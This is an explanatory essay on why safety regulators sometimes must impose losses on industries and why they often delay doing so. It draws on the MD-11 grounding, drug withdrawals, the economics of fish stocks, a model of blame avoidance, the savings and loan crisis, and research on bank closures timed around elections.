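# When Safety Regulation Must Destroy Industry Value, and What Keeps Regulators Willing to Do It

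## The kinds of loss that safety regulation imposes

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether a risky activity may continue and on what terms. They decide, for example, whether a medicine stays on sale, how many fish a fleet may land, and which aircraft may fly. Industries can bear the cost of much of what regulators require, and some of it attracts customers. But regulators can meet some safety duties only by taking away things that firms and workers were counting on, and officials with full power to do so often wait. In a recent American case, however, regulators acted within days to ground the MD-11, a three-engined cargo jet.

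On 4 November 2025, the left engine and its pylon tore away from the wing of a UPS MD-11 during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. Three pilots and twelve people on the ground died, according to Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*. Four days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred every MD-11 from flying until its owner had inspected it and made any repairs by a method the agency approved. On 14 November the FAA added the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar engine mounts, bringing the total to 167 US-registered aircraft. The FAA wrote in the published order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), that the cause was still under investigation and that it had "no definitive data" on what compliance would cost. It also skipped the usual public comment period, as US law allows when an agency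 finds good cause.

UPS and FedEx both reported costs from the MD-11 grounding. UPS (2026) retired its whole MD-11 fleet before the end of 2025 and took an after-tax charge of $137 million to write it off. FedEx (2026) kept most of its MD-11s and waited for the grounding to end. It told investors in March that the grounding had reduced its adjusted operating income by $120 million in the quarter from December to February, through lost revenue and higher operating costs, and that it expected to lose up to $55 million more in the next quarter.

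These figures should not be added together, because one is the book value of aircraft that UPS will never fly again and the other is the pre-tax profit lost in one quarter. The FAA also did not cause all of the loss. *FAA Orders Grounding of MD-11 Planes After Kentucky Crash* (Brennan, Katz and FitzGerald, 2025) reported that UPS announced it was grounding its MD-11s on the Friday night, a day before the FAA acted. UPS also chose to retire the jets instead of repairing them, and described this as speeding up a fleet modernisation it had already planned.

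### Industry value and loss imposition

Industry value means the profits, jobs, asset prices and research output that an industry stands to gain from carrying on as it is. Losses are measured against what would have happened without the regulation, and last year's results are a poor guide to that. FedEx's adjusted operating income rose by 7% in the quarter when the grounding cost it $120 million, and it would have risen further without the grounding. Any figure for lost value is therefore an estimate, usually made by the firm that bore the loss.

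Regulation can also affect parties within an industry differently. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, remarks that governments can hardly regulate without creating winners and losers. Boeing, for example, is responsible for the MD-11's design and also sells the replacements. FedEx has ordered 16 new Boeing freighters as it prepares to retire its MD-11s by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).

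Divergence means that meeting a safety duty lowers industry value over the period that firms and politicians care about, and coincidence means that meeting it protects or raises that value. Which of the two applies can depend on the length of the period. The grounding clearly cost FedEx money over one quarter. Over ten years, the FAA may have been protecting FedEx from something worse, since the company might have lost the fleet and many customers if a second engine had been lost. A chief executive who reports every three months, or a minister with an election next spring, has reason to use the shorter period.

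Loss imposition is a government decision that knowingly makes an identifiable group worse off. The FAA could not say how much its grounding order would cost, but it knew who would pay because it had their names on a register. A lower speed limit, by contrast, delays millions of drivers by a few minutes each and gives none of them much reason to take legal action.

### Withdrawal, suspension, reduction and prohibition

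Permanent withdrawal causes the most direct loss. When a drug is withdrawn, as the painkiller Vioxx was, the maker loses its sales at once, its shareholders lose money almost as quickly, and patients who did well on the drug have to find another. A regulator could in principle let the drug back, but by then doctors will have moved their patients to other treatments and some of the patent term will have passed, so little of the value returns.

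A temporary suspension, such as the grounding of the MD-11 or of Boeing's 737 MAX, costs owners and operators money from the first day until flights resume. They can return the aircraft to service but cannot recover the lost months of flying. FedEx began flying MD-11s again in May 2026, half a year after the order, and FedEx (2026) told investors on 23 June that four were flying. Reuters put the fleet at 29, most of them in service by the end of September. Even so, FedEx permanently retired five others. The regulator intended the suspension to be temporary, but the FAA set a condition for return and no date, so each owner had to decide whether an old aircraft was worth the repair and the wait.

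A reduction shrinks an activity without ending it. If a government cuts a fishing quota, boat owners, crews and processing plants lose income in the coming season, roughly in proportion to the cut. The fish left in the sea may breed, so the same people could regain some of that income later if the stock recovers and they are still in business when it does. A reduction to zero, as in Canada's closure of its northern cod fishery, is very hard to distinguish from a withdrawal.

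When a government prohibits something before it has any value, almost no loss appears in the accounts. A ban on a line of research immediately takes grants and perhaps careers from a few scientists. The larger losses, if any, fall on future patients and firms that would have used the results, and they do not know who they are. Officials can lift the ban at any time, but they cannot restore the lost years of research, and nobody can say what those years would have produced. This kind of loss fits the definition of loss imposition least well, since only the scientists are identifiable. It may be politically easier to impose for that reason, and it is certainly harder to check afterwards.

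The harder a loss is to reverse, the surer an official needs to be before imposing it. If an aircraft is grounded for six months and turns out to be sound, its owner loses six months of use, whereas the maker of a drug withdrawn on the same quality of evidence may lose the product for good. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for less proof before a suspension than before a withdrawal, as long as the suspension ends once the doubt is gone.

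### Wrongful loss and missed harm

A health inspector who suspects salmonella in a café's kitchen can close the café or let it stay open while a laboratory runs tests. If she closes it for a week and the laboratory finds nothing, the owner has lost a week's takings and some regulars. This is a wrongful loss, meaning a loss imposed on an activity that was in fact safe enough to continue. If she lets it stay open and twenty diners are ill by the time the laboratory finds salmonella, their illness is a missed harm, meaning harm that occurs because a regulator did not act. Neither term implies that she was at fault, because even the best decision available to her that day could have turned out to be wrong.

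The Louisville crash looks like missed harm on a large scale. Funk reports that Boeing had recommended detailed inspections of the bearings inside the engine mounts years earlier, but UPS never required its mechanics to do them. UPS told investigators it hadn't because Boeing had also said, incorrectly, that a failed bearing would not endanger the flight. At hearings in May 2026, officials from both Boeing and the FAA conceded that they had misunderstood the risk. The bearings sit so deep that mechanics have to remove each engine to examine them properly, which is expensive, and no one made the inspections compulsory. If the FAA had imposed that smaller loss in time by requiring them, it might have prevented both the deaths and the much larger loss that followed. This remains uncertain because, in July, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, had yet to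 publish its final report, and Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the board and the FAA, said Boeing, UPS, the FAA and a maintenance contractor all played some part in the failure.

By their own account, the FAA's officials had not understood that the conditions for using their power were met. Their inaction therefore does not look like forbearance, which is a regulator's choice not to use a power even though the conditions for using it are met. The distinction matters because better inspection data would help a regulator that does not know the conditions are met, but would do little for one that knows and waits.

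Regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it regulates, is only one explanation of forbearance, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. An official who answers to such politicians could hold back even if the industry had not lobbied.

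The grounding was apparently not a wrongful loss for the type as a whole. Investigators found fatigue cracking in a part that joins the engine to the wing, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, and the FAA let the jets return only once operators had replaced a particular structural component on each one. The grounding could still have been a wrongful loss for individual aircraft, because some may have had sound mounts and their owners lost the same months as everyone else. But the FAA had no way to identify those aircraft on 8 November, and the inspections were meant to find out which they were.

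In that state of ignorance, a regulator's decision depends on the burden of proof, which is the rule on who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody can. Until 8 November, an MD-11 could fly unless someone showed that the type was unsafe. From that day, it stayed on the ground unless its owner could satisfy the FAA that it was fit to fly. Shifting the burden this way reduces missed harm but increases wrongful losses, and only better evidence can reduce both.

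### Canada and the United States compared

Political scientists have mostly studied loss imposition away from safety, in areas such as pensions, taxes and public spending. Pal and Weaver, in *The Government Taketh Away* (2003), brought together case studies of how Canada and the United States do it. They sorted losses by who bears them:

- geographically concentrated losses, such as military base closures and nuclear waste sites
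- geographically dispersed losses, such as cuts to pensions and health care
- losses imposed on business, for which the cases were telecommunications deregulation and tobacco control
- symbolic losses, where one side of a moral dispute sees the law go against it, as with abortion and gun control

A 2006 review in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science* noted that the edited volume it covered never defined loss and relied on examples instead. Most losses from safety decisions would count as business losses, though a fishing quota also imposes a geographically concentrated loss, since the boats and processing plants tend to be in the same few harbours.

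Canada and the United States make a good comparison because their constitutions distribute power differently. In Canada's Westminster system, a prime minister with a parliamentary majority controls both the executive and the legislature. In the United States, the president and Congress hold separate powers, and a group facing a loss can look for an ally in either. Theorists therefore expected Canada to impose losses more easily, though they recognized that concentrated power also lets voters know exactly whom to blame. Pal and Weaver found that American institutions gave opponents more chances to resist in some sectors, but they judged the outcomes in most sectors "strikingly similar".

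Doughty (2004), reviewing the book for *The Innovation Journal*, thought the editors had drawn a weaker conclusion than their evidence supported. By his count, Canada was more able to impose losses in 15 of the book's 26 policy areas, the United States was more able in four, and the two were about even in seven. He also disputed one of the four areas credited to the United States. The book treated Canada's lack of any abortion law after 1988 as an inability to act, but he read it as a decision to leave things alone.

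The objection to the word "similar" is fair, but both readings can be right, because Doughty was referring to capacity and the editors to outcomes. If Canadian governments have more power to impose losses than American ones but impose much the same losses, some of that power goes unused, and fear of blame is an obvious candidate for the reason. Forbearance may therefore be a habit of whole governments as well as of agencies. Similar results might also come from shared pressures, since Canada and the United States are neighbours that copy each other's policies and face many of the same economic conditions. Doughty lists emulation and globalisation among the factors that complicate the book's comparison. If those pressures explain the results, the similarity would be weak evidence about the effect of constitutions either way.

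If a change of constitution alters outcomes only modestly, as the book suggests, while the ease of imposing a loss varies between sectors in the same country, then the arrangements inside each sector deserve more of the attention. The book does not prove that constitutions are unimportant, and its evidence on safety is limited. Only one of its two business cases, tobacco control, concerns a dangerous product, and neither resembles an overnight grounding.

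In safety regulation, those arrangements are mostly agencies. Congress did not vote on grounding the MD-11. An acting deputy director in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service signed the published order, and needed neither a public consultation nor a cost estimate to do so. A Westminster parliament would probably have made no difference. The rules that mattered were about who may issue such an order, on what evidence, and who has to prove what before the aircraft fly again. Other agencies work under different rules. Some have a promotional mandate, a legal duty to help the industry grow, alongside the duty to keep it safe. Some face a binding limit, a legal ceiling or trigger that decision-makers may not relax case by case, while others may reweigh each loss whenever the industry asks.

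## When safety serves an industry and when it costs it

People who run airlines and drug companies often say that safety is good for business. Where they are right, a regulator has an easier job, because a firm that looks far enough ahead will want roughly what the regulator wants. Their argument usually rests on four premises:

- Buyers cannot judge safety for themselves, so they hold back from products they would otherwise buy.
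- One firm's accident frightens customers away from every firm.
- Firms can pass the cost of safety on to their customers.
- A regulator's approval certifies quality and gives buyers the confidence they lacked.

In an industry that meets all four conditions, safety and the industry's interests should coincide most of the time. Commercial aviation comes closest to meeting them. The drug industry fits less well, and fisheries and research hardly fit at all.

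### Approval as a certificate of quality

A passenger cannot inspect an engine mount, and a patient learns little about a tablet by looking at it. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose half of all drugs are worth $100 to a patient and the other half are worth nothing. A patient who cannot tell them apart will pay $50 at most, so a company whose good drug costs $60 to make will stop selling it. *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (Katz, 2007) applied this idea to drug regulation, which many people see mainly as a source of cost and delay.

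*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how approval might solve the problem. A firm and a regulator both know only roughly how good a new product is, though the firm has the better guess. The firm can pay for up to two trials, whose results both sides see, and then either submits the product or gives up. If the firm submits it, the regulator approves or rejects it, using a higher standard than the firm's own.

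A hypothetical example shows the effect of the higher standard. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and each firm starts with as much information as ten trials would provide. A good product has an expected quality of 0.40 and a weaker one 0.30. The regulator requires 0.41, so both need more testing. One successful trial raises the good product's estimate to 0.45. The weaker product needs two successes to reach 0.42, and its maker may decide that the trials are not worth paying for. Without the regulator, both firms would have gone to market without further testing, and nobody would have learned more about either product.

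In the model, buyers gain from this testing even if the average product becomes hardly any safer, because they are less uncertain about what they are getting. They buy more and switch more readily to better products. But the model has only one firm and leaves out some of the costs of approval, and Carpenter and colleagues say that it does not by itself justify an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

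A certificate is worth something only if the agency sometimes refuses or revokes it. In Scholars Strategy Network's *The Vital Mission of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Carpenter credits the FDA with creating a market in which producers and purchasers can operate with confidence. He also describes how the agency removed hundreds of drugs in the 1970s because they did not deliver the promised benefits. His team's preliminary estimate was that the removals may have saved tens of thousands of lives. The makers of those drugs lost their sales, while other companies benefited from any extra confidence in the remaining drugs.

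Critics doubt that the certificate needs a ban behind it. *Where Is the Market Failure Argument for the Interventions We Have?*, an essay on a website critical of the FDA, argues that nobody has identified a systematic error by doctors and patients that the agency's veto corrects. The FDA could instead publish its verdicts and let doctors prescribe what they like. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the main reason to think this would work less well: firms run trials to the agency's standard because they cannot sell their drugs otherwise. The dispute is therefore about how much testing firms would pay for if approval were optional, which the model assumes rather than measures.

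Carpenter and Ezell also explain why an established drug company may behave well even when a particular decision costs it money. It earns most from its newest products, so it expects to return to the FDA soon and wants the agency's good opinion. A start-up with a single drug has much less reason to care. Established companies may also gain from regulation because a rule that keeps others out of a market can raise the value of the firms already in it. AI Now Institute (2024), which sees strong arguments for this kind of regulation, concedes that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition.

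Certification does little for a fishing fleet because quotas protect fish stocks rather than the people who eat the fish. Cod caught over quota tastes the same as any other cod. An eco-label might persuade some shoppers to pay more, but most of the benefit of catching less is the fish left in the sea.

### When one firm's accident hurts the others

If a crash made people stop flying, every airline would have reason to want strict rules for its competitors. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, looked for this effect in the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. They found evidence that passengers switched to the crashed airline's direct competitors. They also found that the crash caused a loss for other airlines regardless of how much they competed with the crashed airline. A close rival can therefore gain, or at least lose less, while the industry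 as a whole loses.

The wider loss may not last. After the crash in Washington in January 2025, Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) reported that an analyst at Raymond James expected no long-term effect on demand for US air travel, and compared the crash with the Colgan Air crash of 2009. The analyst made this forecast within days of the crash. If the forecast was right, airlines have less to fear from one another's accidents than the argument implies. But passengers may stay calm because crashes are so rare, which is partly a result of regulation. Demand after a crash in a well-regulated system is therefore weak evidence of how demand would respond in a badly regulated one.

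An accident also affects firms that are not rivals. In *The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*, Collings, Corbet and colleagues (2022) studied share prices after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and found that bad news for Boeing hurt airlines with large MAX orders, and low-cost carriers and leasing companies in particular. A grounding that hurts Boeing and those customers may still protect air travel in general and benefit airlines that fly only Airbus jets.

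Drug withdrawals show how hard it is to say in advance whether rivals will gain. Vioxx belonged to a class of painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, which are gentler on the stomach than older drugs, and its maker Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because of heart attacks. The class had two other members, Celebrex and Bextra. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, followed prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After adjusting for existing trends, their estimates come to these changes:

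| Drug or class | Change in prescriptions after Vioxx was withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Bextra | down 52% |
| Celebrex | up 16% |
| All COX-2 inhibitors, including Vioxx | down 27% |
| Older anti-inflammatories, such as ibuprofen | up 9% |
| Other painkillers | up 16% |

Celebrex prescriptions later fell by more than they had risen, after Pfizer withdrew Bextra in April 2005 at the FDA's request and the FDA called for its strongest warning on Celebrex. Collins and colleagues suspect that some patients over-reacted and stopped taking drugs that would have helped them. But patients who had already stopped taking Bextra turned out to have been prudent.

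Evidence from other withdrawals is also mixed. Cawley and Rizzo (2005) first reported that when a drug is withdrawn, the remaining drugs in its class benefit on the whole. In the published version, *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (2008), they found stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. They thought rivals were more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had been a big seller and rivals didn't share its fault. An earlier study by Dranove and Olsen, which Collins and colleagues review, found no significant effect on rivals' sales, but their share prices fell, perhaps because investors expected tighter regulation.

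In research, an accident at one laboratory can hurt the others. After US federal laboratories mishandled dangerous samples in 2014, the government paused funding for some virus experiments at laboratories that had done nothing wrong. Scientists therefore have an interest in one another's safety. The rest of the argument hardly applies to them, since most have no customers to reassure and their grants do not grow when experiments become more expensive.

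### Who can pass on the cost

A safety rule that costs every airline $5 a passenger will probably add about $5 to fares. Some people will stop flying, but no airline will gain an advantage over another. The MD-11 grounding, however, affected only the owners of one family of aircraft. FedEx could hardly pass the cost on to its customers when its competitors were still flying other aircraft.

Drug companies can recover some of the cost of trials through the price of a patented medicine. They cannot recover the cost of a withdrawal that way, because they can no longer sell the medicine. A fishing crew with a smaller quota may get a better price for its catch if fish become scarce, but not if supermarkets can buy the same fish from another country. A firm's ability to pass on a cost therefore depends on whether its competitors face the same cost, and the measures that cost a firm the most usually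 target one product.

### Colin Clark's fish

Taking a long view does not necessarily settle these conflicts. A quota cut hurts the crews who fish today and helps those who fish in ten years, but in 1973 Colin Clark of the University of British Columbia showed that even an owner who expected to be there in ten years might not choose the cut. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his warning that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

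Suppose a company owns a fish stock worth 100 that grows by 5% a year, and it can earn 10% on its money elsewhere. Catching only the yearly growth earns it 5 a year for ever, while catching everything now and banking the 100 earns it 10. At 10% interest, an income of 5 a year is worth 50 today, half of what the company gets by catching all the fish now. The gap widens if the company lets the whole stock grow instead. After twenty years the stock would be worth 265, while 100 banked today would be worth 673.

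The owner in this example is neither short-sighted nor competing with anyone. Teaching slides from the University of Utah apply the same arithmetic to a wood whose trees grow by 1% a year when the interest rate is 2%. Any safety measure that protects a slowly growing asset faces the same difficulty. At an interest rate of 10%, a benefit of 100 that arrives in twenty years is worth about 15 today.

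The last fish usually costs more to catch than the first, because boats have to search longer, but the example assumes it doesn't. Suppose the stock is 100 tonnes and a tonne sells for 1. Catching a tonne costs 0.20 when the stock is full, 0.50 when 40 tonnes are left, and 1 when 20 are left. Below 20 tonnes every catch loses money, so nobody fishes the stock out.

With the same growth and interest rates as before, the owner does best by fishing down to 40 tonnes and then taking the 2 tonnes the stock adds each year. At that point, catching another tonne would bring a profit of 0.50 now but reduce later profits by 0.05 a year, a loss also worth 0.50 at 10% interest. Competing boats would keep fishing until the stock fell to 20 tonnes, where the profit disappears. If the interest rate were 5%, the owner would not fish the stock down at all.

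Rising costs therefore rule out extinction here, but safety and the owner's interests can still diverge. A regulator who thought safety required at least 60 tonnes would have to impose a loss on the owner.

In real fisheries, costs can reverse the conflict. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) studied four fisheries in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In each, the stock that gave the largest profit over time was bigger than the stock that gave the largest sustainable catch, the target many regulators use. According to the University of Washington, having more fish in the water let boats take the same catch, or slightly less, with 20 to 30% less effort. An owner of such a fishery would want more caution than the usual rule requires. Hilborn added that this works only where fishers hold secure rights to part of the catch, since otherwise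 they will race to catch the fish before others do.

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, still maintained that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton, in a reply with the same main title, answered that extermination cannot be presumed. They showed that the most profitable stock may be large even when fish breed slowly and the discount rate, the interest rate used to value future income, is much higher than their growth rate. The two positions are compatible, because extinction can be profitable but often is not, depending on how steeply a fishery's costs rise as the stock shrinks. Costs may rise very little for fish that swim in dense shoals, because a boat that finds a shoal can fill its nets even if few shoals remain.

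Clark's result can fail for other reasons. Fish often breed faster when fewer compete for food, so a stock that grows by 5% when it is large might grow by 12% when it is small, and the owner would then stop fishing it down. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when profit does not rise in proportion to the catch, as when a large catch lowers the price, extinction is profitable only if the stock is small to begin with. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that if a species needs some minimum number to survive, it can be profitable to eliminate a small enough stock whatever the interest rate. Divergence may therefore be worst for badly depleted stocks, which are the ones a regulator most needs to protect.

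Even a profitable recovery may not benefit the people who made sacrifices for it. Quaas and Stoeven (2013) calculated that workers, fish processors and owners of capital lose when a fishery moves to efficient harvests under private ownership, unless the stock is severely depleted and the discount rate is low. For north-east Arctic cod, they found the losses could be substantial. Most people in a harbour can therefore have good reason to object to a change that raises the industry's total value.

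### Blame in aviation and drugs

Regulators' incentives differ between industries too. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) argued that AI companies should have to prove their models safe, citing the FDA as one precedent. In the forum debate, one reader objected that the FDA had often kept out good medicines, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another replied that aviation regulators have an easier task, because people blame the FDA both for approving bad drugs and for delaying good ones, while hardly anyone complains about the money lost to too much caution in aviation.

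The aviation record offers some support for this. Devanney, who writes about regulation, cites the FAA as an agency that let its industry advance. Since the 1930s the real cost of flying a seat one mile has fallen by a factor of more than 20, and speeds have risen fivefold. Better engines would explain much of that under almost any regulator, but few people accuse an agency with such a record of holding back progress.

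Some critics do call the FAA too cautious. Dourado, in *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, calls the regulation of airliners "nothing short of maniacal" and says that certifying a new one can cost billions of dollars. The target is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight-hours. But Dourado also explains that the FAA holds small private aircraft to looser standards than airliners, and discusses MOSAIC, a rule that gives light aircraft more freedom. People seldom call the FAA too cautious, perhaps partly because it is less cautious where customers would resent the cost.

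European regulators met more resistance in April 2010, when they closed much of the continent's airspace because of ash from an Icelandic volcano. Airlines complained loudly that the closure went too far, and within a week the authorities allowed flights through thin ash. Stranded passengers had few other ways home, whereas parcels could travel on other aircraft when the FAA grounded the MD-11. Regulators are probably blamed for caution mainly when people have no substitute for what they have taken away, which is more often the case with medicines than with aircraft.

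Drug regulators are blamed for both errors, but more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying useful ones. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the FDA is too cautious because it gets the blame for unexpected side effects, while nobody blames it for people who die waiting for a treatment. But the essay itself blames the FDA for those deaths, and many economists have made the same complaint. Still, a patient harmed by an approved drug can name the drug and the agency that approved it, while a patient who died before a drug arrived may never have heard of it. Excess caution in aviation could also have hidden victims, if higher fares lead people to drive, which is more dangerous. The two industries do differ, but less than the forum debate suggests, and regulators in both hear more about harm they failed to prevent than about losses caused by excess caution.

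### Questions for a new case

These questions help to tell divergence from coincidence when a regulator is considering a particular measure:

1. If the harm became public, would customers leave the whole industry or only move to a competitor? Coincidence is more likely if they would leave.
2. Would customers notice and value the extra safety if a regulator vouched for it? If not, as with most fish, the measure will not bring in more sales.
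3. Do all competitors bear the cost? If only one does, it cannot raise its prices, and divergence is likely for that firm even if the industry gains.
4. Will the people who pay receive the benefit, and will they still be in business when it arrives?
5. Does the value that the measure protects grow faster than money would elsewhere, once the rising cost of using it up is counted? If it does not, a patient owner may oppose the measure as firmly as an impatient one.
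6. Will the firm soon need the regulator's approval for something else? If so, it may accept a loss that it would otherwise fight.

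## Why regulators hold back, and the evidence from banking

A small model shows how even an honest official who has read the evidence correctly can wait too long to act if, like the politicians Weaver described, they care most about avoiding blame.

Let p be the chance that an activity will cause a serious harm, H the size of that harm in money, and L the loss that stopping the activity would impose. If stopping it removes the danger, society gains on average from acting when

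p × H > L

The official answers for only part of each amount. Let a be the share of the harm that people would blame on the official for not acting, and b the share of the loss that they would blame on the official for acting. An official who only wants to avoid blame acts when

p × a × H > b × L

In an invented example, a product has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and banning it would cost its makers $200 million. The official should impose the ban because it would prevent $500 million in expected harm, more than it would cost. But after a disaster, most of the blame would go to the makers and to earlier officials, so the official gives the expected harm a weight (a) of only 0.2. The official would be held responsible for the ban, so its cost gets a weight (b) of 1. The official therefore compares $100 million of harm with $200 million of cost and delays the ban.

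With these figures, society gains from a ban once the chance of harm passes 2%, but the official does not act until it passes 10%. The official's threshold is always society's threshold multiplied by b/a. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the official would ban the product once the risk passed 0.4%, when the losses from a ban would still exceed the expected harm.

The model assumes that the official knows p, has the power and money to act, and cares only about blame. Officials who also care about the public will behave as if a and b were closer together. But even they may notice that, at a 5% risk, 19 out of 20 bans would stop a product that would not have caused the disaster.

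### What sets the two shares

Suppose four companies make the product and each would lose $50 million, enough to justify spending heavily on lawyers. The $500 million benefit, spread over 100 million people, comes to $5 each, so hardly anyone would write to a minister about it. The companies will probably organise and the public probably won't because, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), each member of a large group can leave the work to the others. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that measures with concentrated costs and scattered benefits usually need a campaigner who can rouse the public, often after a scandal. Public attention then fades, while the companies still deal with the agency every week.

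People can blame an official only for harm they can trace to the official's decision. An air crash is obvious, but if a drug causes extra heart attacks among people who often have them anyway, the harm may show up only in statistics. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the official's successor will probably get the blame. An election next spring gives the official more reason to hold back, since the industry's losses would come before the vote and most of the safety benefit after it.

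An official who hopes for a job in the industry may want to seem friendly, although a firm might pay more for someone known for understanding and enforcing the rules. An official who approved a product has to admit a mistake to withdraw it, as drug regulators sometimes must, and the embarrassment adds to any blame for the loss.

Regulators also rely on firms for much of what they know, which affects their estimate of p. Between inspections, US bank supervisors depend largely on figures the banks report each quarter, according to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

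In the best-known theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A captured official might treat the industry's loss as a personal one, which raises b, or hear only the industry's view of the risk, which lowers p. The right remedy depends on whether capture or fear of blame is holding the official back. A ban on taking industry jobs might help with capture, but it would do little for an official who fears blame.

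### The savings and loan crisis

Banking offers some of the best evidence on forbearance. Bank regulators have a fairly clear standard for when to act, and where a government insures deposits, much of the cost of waiting appears in the insurance fund's accounts.

American savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took savers' deposits and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at rates fixed for many years. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than they earned on old mortgages. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The fund that insured thrifts, which was separate from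 the FDIC's fund for banks, held $6.3 billion.

The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, kept most of them open by relaxing the test of solvency. A thrift's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, and this capital absorbs losses before the insurer has to. The Board lowered the minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. It also broadened what counted as capital. If a thrift took over another that had mortgages worth $80,000 and owed savers $100,000, it could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

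Insolvent thrifts could therefore keep attracting insured deposits and lending them to property developers. The owners kept the profit if the loans paid off, but the insurer bore most of the loss if the loans failed. The crisis cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion by the FDIC's count. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* gives a later figure of $124 billion for taxpayers and about $30 billion for healthy thrifts and banks.

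Comparing $25 billion with $160 billion probably exaggerates the cost of waiting, because the government paid the larger sum years later, and some of it went on thrifts that were still solvent, or did not exist, in early 1983. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, made a fairer comparison. They studied 952 thrifts that had failed to meet the capital standard at the end of 1979 and were still independent a year later. They revalued the thrifts' loans and deposits at market interest rates and estimated that resolving all the insolvent ones in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion. By July 1992, regulators had directly closed 361 of the 952, at a cost of $20.34 billion in 1980 money after discounting for interest.

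The estimated cost of early closure depends on assumptions about how long the mortgages would last, but even the highest estimate, $14.71 billion, is well below the cost of waiting. The figure for waiting also leaves out thrifts that still needed closing and those that had merged into others that failed. DeGennaro and Thomson acknowledge that a study by Benston and Carhill suggested forbearance had not been costly. Interest rates fell sharply after 1982, as regulators had bet they would, but the thrifts' losses still grew.

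Some thrifts recovered. In July 1992, 186 of the 952 were still independent, and 126 of those had tangible capital above 4% of assets. Closing them in 1980 would have taken a working business from their owners. But only 55 of the 952 had been solvent at market values in 1979, so most of the survivors had been insolvent then. They survived partly because interest rates fell. Their recovery does not show that waiting to close them was a good risk for the taxpayers who insured them.

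Several explanations of the delay fit the record:

- Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell.
- The insurance fund could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts, and the Reagan administration opposed spending public money on them and did not want to alarm the public.
- The thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them, and their lobbyists had helped to write the law on supervision.
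- The industry regularly hired away experienced examiners. In 1984 the Board paid its examiners $24,775 on average, while the Federal Reserve paid $37,900.

When the Board tried to tighten its rules from 1984, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it, and some critics called its officials "Gestapo-like". Capture clearly played a part, but forbearance also hurt much of the industry. Insolvent thrifts in Texas offered depositors such high interest that sound banks there had to pay about half a percentage point more than banks elsewhere. Politicians escaped most of the blame while the losses grew. Both parties had helped cause the problem, and neither made much of it in the 1988 presidential campaign.

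Fear of voters doesn't always stop governments from imposing losses early. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, compared American and British pension reforms. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest peacetime tax increase to support future pensions, while Margaret Thatcher's government mostly postponed the costs, even though it had a large majority and far more central control. Jacobs argues that organised interests accept costs now when they cannot shift a problem onto someone else. Thrift owners could shift their losses onto the deposit insurer, so they had a strong reason to ask for more time.

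### Bank closures around elections

Many causes are at work in a single crisis, so it is hard to say how much the fear of blame mattered. Elections are a better test, because a bank's finances do not follow the electoral calendar. If regulators waited only because they lacked information, they should close about as many failing banks before an election as after it.

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets between 1994 and 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks. They were much less likely to do so before an election than after it, and the difference remained after controlling for the state of the economy and of each bank. The banks they took over or closed had been losing 1.9% of their assets a year on average, which suggests that many had been in trouble for some time.

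Liu and Ngo (2014) found that American banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. These elections follow a fixed schedule, so there is less reason to worry that governments chose to hold them at quiet moments. The reduction was about twice as large in states where the governor also controlled both houses of the legislature. A governor with that much control can probably delay failures more easily and, like a Westminster prime minister, is easier to blame.

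Neither study rules out capture, since bankers' donations may matter most just before a vote. But the timing is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

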